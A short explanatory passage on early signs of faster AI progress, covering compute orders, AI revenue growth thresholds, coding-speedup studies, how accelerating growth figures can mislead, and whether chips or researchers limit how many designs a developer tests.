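Growth in computing gives the longest warning, because a fall in orders shows up well before a fall in tests. Revenue is another early sign, according to the AI Futures Project. It wrote in December 2025 that AI revenue growth of at least fourfold in 2026 would be evidence for an earlier arrival of very capable AI, and that growth of twofold or less would be evidence for a later one. Anthropic's fourteenfold growth in the first half of 2026 was far above fourfold, but Anthropic is only one company. The group also hoped for regular studies of how much AI speeds up coding, which would be better evidence about the supply of designs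 than revenue is.

Accelerating growth in the number of designs tested is easy to misread. Ord gives the example of an AI measure growing by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under economists' usual equations, this would be growth towards infinity, but the same numbers also fit a curve that never gets there. Similarly, a developer that tests 100 designs one month, 200 the next and 400 the month after may only be moving chips from customers to research, a source of growth that runs out once research has all of them.

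The most important sign for the small-scale count is whether the developer is shorter of chips or of researchers, which only the developer knows. If chips are scarcer, researchers will have a backlog of designs to try, and a new data centre will shorten it within weeks of opening. If researchers are scarcer, the new machines will mostly go to larger training runs and to customers, and the number of designs tested each month will hardly change.
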